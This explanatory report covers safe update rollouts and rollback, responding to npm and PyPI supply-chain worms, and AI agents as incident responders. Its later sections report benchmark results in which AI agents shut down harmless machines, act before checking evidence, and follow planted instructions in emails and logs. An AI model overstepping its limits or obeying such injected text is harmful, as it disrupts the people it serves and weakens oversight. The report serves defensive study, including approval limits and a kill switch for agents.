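CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, so software should be able to halt a rollout without waiting for a person. The threshold for halting is hard to choose. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* warns that loose thresholds let bad versions through and tight ones block useful changes.

Suppose 300 agents normally have three crashes a day between them. If crashes happen independently, the chances are roughly:

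| Halt after | Harmless update halted by mistake | Update that doubles crashes halted | Update that quadruples crashes halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 crashes | 18% | 71% | 99% |
| 8 crashes | 1% | 26% | 91% |

In the early stages, five is probably the better threshold, because a mistaken halt only delays the update and requires someone to investigate. A single decoy alarm should halt the rollout, since a harmless update shouldn't trigger any.

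The rule also has to count an agent that stops responding as a failure. A crashed computer can't send an error report, so a system that counts only these reports could record fewer of them during an outage and widen the rollout. It is safer to count how many agents are still connected and finishing tasks.

### Rolling back after agents have passed changes on

AWS recommends that an automatic rollback take less than five minutes, and that companies practise it every quarter. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what agents did with the new one, though. They may have merged code, updated lockfiles, sent messages or saved faulty notes that other agents rely on. The rollback then has four steps:

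1. Stop the affected agents from merging, publishing or sending anything.
2. Restore the baseline of all six components.
3. Find everything the agents produced since the update. This is much easier if each code change, message and saved note carries the version that produced it.
4. Trace which other agents used that work, and check or reverse their work too.

The third and fourth steps become much shorter if the company holds the first group's work until the watching period ends, because it can then discard the work. Holding the work delays it by a day for those agents' users, which is another reason to choose tasks that aren't urgent.

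An update can cause tasks that are already running to misread their data. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives the example of a fraud-checking agent whose tool rates transactions from 0 to 10. The tool gives one transaction an 8, which is highly suspicious. If an update changed the scale to 0–100 before the agent acted, the same 8 would look harmless. A rollback can cause the reverse error. Each task should therefore finish on the version it started with, unless that version is dangerous, in which case the company should stop the task and restart it from the beginning.

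If a company has set a minimum version for Claude Code that is newer than the baseline, the updater will not go back to the baseline. A maximum version is useful in an emergency because it can stop newer versions from starting.

In July 2026, Microsoft released a function that returns a whole Windows 11 computer to an earlier state. Administrators can't yet start it remotely, but Microsoft plans to allow this, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026).

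Rolling back an update does not undo the theft of credentials. Grafana Labs detected malicious activity from the TanStack attack on May 11, 2026, and quickly replaced many of its tokens, but it missed one. Attackers used that token to reach its GitHub repositories and demanded a ransom on May 16. Grafana Labs later found that a build job it had considered clean had been compromised. If an update may have contained malware, a company should treat the first group of agents that received it as compromised, even if every agent is back on the old version.

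### Choosing who goes first

The people who release an update should normally try it first, because they know it is new and can recognise and fix faults. But their machines may not resemble everyone else's. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, they didn't initially reproduce the problems that users reported, and the company now wants more of them to use the exact public version. David Weston, a security executive at Microsoft, told CRN that releasing updates in rings, or successive groups, guards against false assumptions about location and hardware. The second group should therefore cover every operating system, programming language and kind of task that the organisation's agents handle.

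People in the first group to get an update take a risk for everyone else, so they should know about it and be able to leave the group. This is easy to arrange with employees but harder with customers, because sending 5% of an agent's traffic to a new version makes those customers testers without asking them. A company should try the update on its own work first, then start with customers who have volunteered. Picking the customers who pay least or are least likely to complain would be unfair and also bad testing, since the company needs to hear about faults. If there aren't enough volunteers, it can choose customers at random and change the group with each update.

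Hospitals and other places where a failure could hurt people should be in a late group for ordinary updates, as should machines that can publish packages. But waiting is risky when an update protects against attacks. For example, a customer who holds CrowdStrike's rules at an old version avoids a faulty new one but also misses the newest detections. Urgent security fixes should go first to the machines that attackers can reach, after a quick test on similar machines.

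## Responding when the window is minutes or hours

Wright warns in *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* that malware in a package can steal credentials within seconds of installation. No response is fast enough to prevent this on the first machines infected, but attackers need time to use what they steal. Wright reports that after the attacks of March 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen credentials within hours and then exploring victims' Amazon cloud accounts. A company therefore has a few hours to revoke stolen credentials, and much less time to keep the malware off its other machines.

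### The response in order

In the table below, the engineer on call is whoever is on security duty, and the incident lead is the one person who makes the high-stakes decisions.

| Step | Ready beforehand | Who may order it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the release | Malware reports from several sources, an isolated machine for reading code | Engineer on call | People still debate it after ten minutes while installations continue |
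| 2. Freeze installation | A proxy that can block a version, and no direct route to the registry | Engineer on call, or software | A test machine can still install the release |
| 3. Pause agents that can install or publish | A list of these agents and CI jobs, and one switch that stops them all | Engineer on call, or software | New entries appear in the install log |
| 4. Find who installed it | Central install logs, a way to scan every machine | Engineer on call | Fewer machines answer than the company owns |
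| 5. Isolate those machines | Remote isolation, tested on each operating system | Engineer on call; incident lead for production servers | The machine still has network connections |
| 6. Preserve evidence | Storage elsewhere, a tool for copying memory | Engineer on call | Somebody restarted the machine first |
| 7. Replace credentials | A list of what each machine can reach, a clean machine to work from | Incident lead | An old credential still works |
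| 8. Rebuild | System images and backups from before the attack | Incident lead | The new machine contacts the attackers' server |
| 9. Search for onward spread | A record of every release the company meant to publish | Incident lead | An outsider finds the infected package first |

The first two steps can overlap. Blocking one version at the proxy does little harm and takes seconds to undo, so the engineer can block it on the first credible warning and lift the block if the warning proves false.

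To confirm that a release is malicious, the engineer checks its exact version and checksum against a malware database or a security company's report. A valid provenance record doesn't prove that the release is safe. VentureBeat reports that Socket's AI scanner flagged all 84 malicious TanStack releases within six minutes, although every one had a valid record.

Opening a compromised repository to investigate it can infect the investigator's machine. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, points out that the files planted in keyv's repository could run the malware when anyone merely opened the folder, including a security engineer studying a copy of the repository or a coding agent asked to inspect it. Investigators should read suspicious code as plain text on an isolated machine, with no editor add-ons or agents running.

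During a worm outbreak, blocking the versions on a published list isn't enough because the list keeps growing. Until it stops growing, the proxy should refuse every release published after the outbreak began. Blocking the attackers' server is even less effective. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop looked up its server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, so the attackers could change the address without updating the malware. On the first day of the attack, they registered a new address at 15:15 UTC, and an infected machine was using it by 16:10.

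Pausing agents should mean suspending them, not closing and reopening them. On the FutureSearch laptop, reopening Cursor brought the LiteLLM malware back.

### Install logs and malware that erases itself

The axios malware removed most of the evidence from the package folder. According to Huntress, its install script deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest, the file that names the version and lists the scripts, with a clean one. The malicious version of plain-crypto-js was 4.2.1, but the clean manifest listed it as 4.2.0, so a tool that read version numbers from the installed files would have reported the harmless release.

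On a laptop, the folder itself remained, which was enough to show an infection. A CI server that wipes its disk after each job would have lost the folder too, and the Linux version of the malware didn't survive a restart. The only evidence that the server had installed it would then be in records kept elsewhere, such as a lockfile, the proxy's download log or an install log already sent to another machine. Wright calls the forensic evidence "limited by design" and tells responders to include build servers in their search.

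Datadog Security Labs describes an open-source tool that blocks known malicious packages and can log every npm and PyPI installation on a developer's machine. Companies should also keep their build logs. Unit 42 says that ChainDrop wrote its own debugging messages to the log when it ran in a build job.

The search has to include transitive dependencies. Marinho expects many teams to wrongly think they don't use keyv, because the popular code checker eslint depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv. The search also has to include the project files that start malware without an installation, because those infections don't appear in install logs.

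Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how a software company searched for the worm behind the May 2026 TanStack attack. The company used its device-management system to search every company machine for a file that the malware leaves behind. Asking engineers to check their own machines would have been slower and less consistent, and someone might have disturbed the malware. The scan found no infections. However, if only 380 of 400 laptops respond to such a scan, the company still doesn't know whether the other 20 are infected.

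### Isolate first, then revoke

The usual first reaction to a stolen token is to revoke it. With some recent worms, that can destroy the victim's files.

On October 8, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of tensorlake, an npm package for a cloud service that runs AI applications. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the malware includes a monitor that repeatedly checks whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If the victim revokes the token, the monitor runs a command supplied by the attackers, which probably deletes files. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, says it wipes the user's home directory, but this is less certain because the attackers choose the command. In the May worm, Infinum's analysis found the deletion command written into the malware.

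Marinho explains how the monitor works in ChainDrop. It contacts GitHub every 60 seconds and runs the command when GitHub answers with an error, as it does for a revoked token. A machine without a network connection gets no answer at all, so the command doesn't run. Isolation also stops the malware from sending out more data. This leads to a fixed order:

1. Tell all technical staff not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs on their own. Infinum sent this message before doing anything else.
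2. Cut the machine's network connection but leave the power on, because its memory is evidence.
3. Copy the monitor's files without running them. They contain the attackers' command and the time the monitor started, and the monitor deletes them after about 24 hours.
4. Stop the monitor and remove the setting that restarts it.
5. Revoke the tokens from a clean machine. Marinho puts the npm token first, because a worm uses it to spread, followed by GitHub, cloud and other credentials.

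The network cut should leave requests unanswered, because if a filter replies to blocked requests with its own error message, the monitor might treat that message as a refusal from GitHub. In the last step, the company has to cancel the old tokens as well as issue new ones, since issuing a new token doesn't disable a stolen one.

Some copies of these worms may not have a working monitor. Unit 42 found the monitor's installer in its ChainDrop sample but no code that ran it. Responders can't quickly tell whether the monitor works, and isolating a laptop causes little disruption, so they should assume that it does.

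Isolating a machine can itself cause damage if it is infected with the older worm Shai-Hulud 2.0, which tries to destroy the user's files when it is cut off. According to Datadog Security Labs, the worm does this when it has no usable GitHub token and no npm credentials, so cutting the network could trigger it on a machine that holds no npm token. GitLab (2025) says the worm checks for this continuously, but the code both companies published appears to check only once per run, which would make the first minutes the most dangerous.

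Responders can pause a virtual machine from outside, which stops every program at once and preserves the memory for investigators. Laptops have no equally safe option, so a recent backup matters more than the order of the response steps.

Responders also can't wait long to revoke stolen tokens. ChainDrop posts some stolen GitHub tokens in public, lightly disguised, and other copies of the worm find and use them. GitHub or npm may also cancel tokens in bulk, which GitLab warned could trigger deletion on thousands of machines at once. If an infected laptop is out of reach, perhaps because its owner is on a flight, the incident lead has to decide whether to revoke its tokens before it can be isolated. A token that can publish a popular package or reach production servers is worth revoking at once, even at the risk of losing the owner's files, but one with little access can wait until somebody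 isolates the laptop.

That wait should last minutes, or hours at most. HackerNoon reports that LiteLLM's maintainers left their build credentials unchanged for five days after the attack on Trivy became public. The attackers used one of those credentials to poison LiteLLM.

### Rebuilding, and looking for onward spread

Huntress and Marinho both advise rebuilding infected machines from a trusted image instead of trying to clean them. After a ChainDrop infection, for example, removing every known malicious file would not prove that a machine was clean, because the worm's server could send further code that the worm would run without saving it to disk. When Unit 42 sent the server a test message, the reply contained no code, but victims may have received some.

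A rebuild can also bring the malware back. HackerNoon warns that a build may have installed LiteLLM in an earlier layer of a container image, even if the finished image doesn't contain it, and recommends building without the cache. The installers' caches need clearing too. Before anyone opens a restored project, somebody should check it for planted editor and agent files.

The last step is to find out what the attackers did with the company's accounts. The main places to look are:

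- The registry, for releases that the company didn't mean to publish.
- GitHub, for new public repositories and build workflows. ChainDrop added a workflow that imitated a standard security check and collected the project's secrets.
- The list of build servers connected to GitHub. Shai-Hulud 2.0 registered infected machines there, which let the attackers run commands on them by posting a discussion on GitHub.
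- Cloud logs, from the time of the first infection onwards.

A company's data may have been stolen even if none of it appears under the company's own GitHub accounts. Datadog Security Labs found that Shai-Hulud 2.0 could publish one victim's secrets through another victim's account.

### One team's clock during the axios attack

Huntress published an unusually detailed account of its response to the axios attack. The first infection on a customer's machine came at 00:23 UTC on March 31, 2026. An analyst first flagged it 86 minutes later, and the first public alarm followed 67 minutes after that. The times below divide the attack into intervals.

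| Interval (UTC) | Minutes | What happened | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:05 to 00:23 | 18 | Socket's scanner has flagged plain-crypto-js, but nobody is infected yet | A proxy that blocks flagged packages |
| 00:23 to 00:58 | 35 | First infection, on a Mac | A rule for installations that download and start a program |
| 00:58 to 01:49 | 51 | First Windows infection, then others | A check for programs with a false name |
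| 01:49 to 02:22 | 33 | Analysts trace the attack from start to finish | Automatic collection of records and malware |
| 02:22 to 02:56 | 34 | Huntress understands the attack, but there is no widely visible warning | A prepared channel to the registry and the public |
| 02:56 to 03:29 | 33 | npm removes the malicious dependency | Faster action by npm |

The analyst, Jevon Ang, noticed the same file, wt.exe, on machines at several unrelated customers. That is the name of Windows Terminal, but the file was a copy of PowerShell, the Windows program that runs scripts. Software can detect a mismatch between a program's name and contents on the first machine, so a simple rule could have saved most of the 51 minutes.

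Saving the 35 minutes before that would have been harder, because many legitimate packages also download a program during installation, so a rule against it would raise false alarms. Such a rule might work on build servers, where the list of expected downloads is short.

Within 11 minutes of Ang raising the alarm, a colleague had recognised the disguised PowerShell, and by 02:17 another had captured the malware's source code. By 02:25 the attackers' server was becoming unreliable, and the team's test machines could no longer fetch the malware. If software had saved a copy at the first alert, the team would not have had to capture one before the server became unavailable. An AI agent could probably have shortened the tracing too, since much of it involved comparing records from many machines.

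The next 34 minutes were mostly a communication problem. If Huntress had warned npm at 02:22, and npm had taken 33 minutes to respond, as it did after the public alarm, npm would have removed the malware at about 02:55.

Socket's verdict came 18 minutes before the first infection, so a company whose proxy acted on it would have needed no responders. This is ordinary filtering and doesn't require the company to run an AI agent. A company with neither a filter nor its own monitoring would have heard of the attack at 02:56 at the earliest, two and a half hours after the first infection Huntress observed.

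### How well AI agents investigate

Agents could help most at night, when a small company may have nobody awake to read an alert. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenders facing attackers like these may have less time than people need to respond.

In the LiteLLM investigation, Claude Code helped find the malware, but only after the engineer questioned its mistaken first conclusion. An agent working alone might have accepted that conclusion and ended the investigation.

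Published evidence on speed is limited. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an AI agent cut the time to assess an alert from 7.5 minutes to 6, but the times were simulated and the test used only six invented alerts. The evidence on accuracy is better.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of them caused by the attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or passing it to a person. The researchers tried five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

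Much of the problem came from searches that found nothing. One design dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned a record, and 99% when none did. This is worrying because some package malware erases itself. If the malware had deleted the malicious axios files from a machine, an agent that searched for them and found none might well declare the machine safe.

Asking the agent to review its answers made them less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

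Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, the second runs the searches, the third challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the fourth decides or asks for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225) and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

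The improvement shows that design matters a great deal, but the 3.1% is probably optimistic because the researchers based the system on mistakes agents made on these same alerts. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two kinds of website scanning, which have little in common with a poisoned package.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases modelled on real cloud incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The paper estimates that human analysts catch 85 to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms. The human figures come from everyday operations, not from the same test, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is better.

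In the category closest to package malware, the execution of malicious files, the agent caught 96.3% of attacks but dismissed only 47.8% of false alarms, probably because the logs contained little about what happened inside each machine. Across all the real attacks, it found 41.9% of the facts that required investigation beyond the alert. It could often tell that something was wrong without working out how far the attacker had got, which responders need to know to replace the right credentials.

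### Wrongful shutdowns and planted evidence

Recognising an attack is easier than choosing what to shut down. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models respond to a simulated incident in which an attacker steals a password and moves through a company's systems. Each model played 40 episodes and could isolate machines, block web addresses and reset accounts. The last column below is calculated from Barnes's results.

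| Model | Episodes in which it shut something down | Episodes with a wrongful shutdown | Share of the episodes in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 of 15 before acting, while GPT-5.2 acted at about step 4. Barnes emphasises that Claude was more restrained, but much of the difference comes from the 15 episodes in which Claude did nothing while an attack was under way. When they acted, all four models usually shut down something harmless as well as the real threat. They took between 46% and 62% of their actions before looking at trustworthy evidence about the target.

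These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The simulation also covered only one type of attack. With 40 episodes, Claude's true rate of wrongful shutdowns, measured at 45%, could plausibly be as low as 31% or as high as 60%. Still, these results don't support giving an agent unrestricted use of such tools.

Barnes also planted instructions in the emails and logs that the models had to read. Crude commands rarely worked, but instructions that fitted the situation influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25% of episodes. Responders can't avoid this risk by ignoring the attackers' text, because it is often evidence they need to investigate the incident.

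Two real worms show how hard it is to judge such text. According to Infinum, the May 2026 worm labelled stolen tokens with a warning that revoking them would wipe the owner's computer. The malware did contain that command, so an agent that ignored the warning could have wiped a developer's files. ChainDrop's label warned that blocking the key would crash customers' production servers, according to Unit 42, which tells victims to revoke the token anyway. An agent that obeyed this warning would have left the tokens active. An agent therefore has to check what the code does, preferably with a second agent that hasn't read the first one's conclusions.

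### What may run without approval

Whether software should isolate a machine before a person has checked it depends on three quantities:

- p is the chance that the machine is infected.
- B is the loss that isolating it now, and not after a person's check, would prevent.
- C is the cost of isolating a healthy machine.

Immediate isolation is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

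p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is $10,000. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $200 in lost work, software should isolate it when the chance of infection is above 2%. If isolating a healthy production server costs $50,000, the chance of infection has to be above 83%. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify isolating one machine and not another.

If the only evidence is an AI agent's suspicion, p may not reach even the lower threshold. If a company gets 1,000 alerts about malicious files and 10 are real, an agent with the error rates that Begimher and colleagues measured would flag about 10 real cases and 517 false ones, so p would be about 1.8%. The false alarms in their test were designed to look suspicious, so everyday ones might be easier to dismiss. An install log that shows the exact malicious version is much stronger evidence, and a simple program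 can find it without a language model.

A sensible division would be:

| Action | Without approval? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block one release at the proxy | Yes | Stays until a person lifts it |
| Pause agents and CI jobs that can install or publish | Yes | They resume after an hour, with new releases still blocked |
| Copy logs, disk contents and memory | Yes | Copies go to storage that the agent can't change |
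| Isolate a laptop or build server | Yes, if the install log shows the malicious version | At most 20 machines an hour; a person must reconnect them |
| Isolate a production server | No | The incident lead decides |
| Revoke a credential | No | Only after isolation, unless the incident lead accepts the risk |
| Stop programs, delete files or rebuild | No | Only after somebody has copied the evidence |

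Isolation shouldn't end automatically, because that would put an infected machine back on the network while everyone slept. The limit of 20 machines protects the company from a faulty rule or a manipulated agent. The on-call engineer can raise the limit in a large outbreak.

The agent that investigates shouldn't hold the credentials for these actions. It can read the logs and send requests to a small, fixed program, which accepts only the actions in the table and checks the install log itself. The attack through Trivy showed that a security tool with powerful access is a valuable target, and an agent that could isolate machines and revoke tokens across a company would be an even more valuable one. The responding agent should run apart from the company's other agents, on a version that has passed the cooldown, and the incident lead needs a way to switch it off and continue by hand.

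A company can rehearse the whole procedure with a harmless package of its own. It has some agents and build servers install the package, then announces without warning that the release is malicious. It measures how many minutes pass before the proxy blocks the package, the last agent stops, and responders finish listing the machines that installed it. Because the organisers know where the package went, they can count how many machines the list missed and how many unaffected ones the responders shut down.
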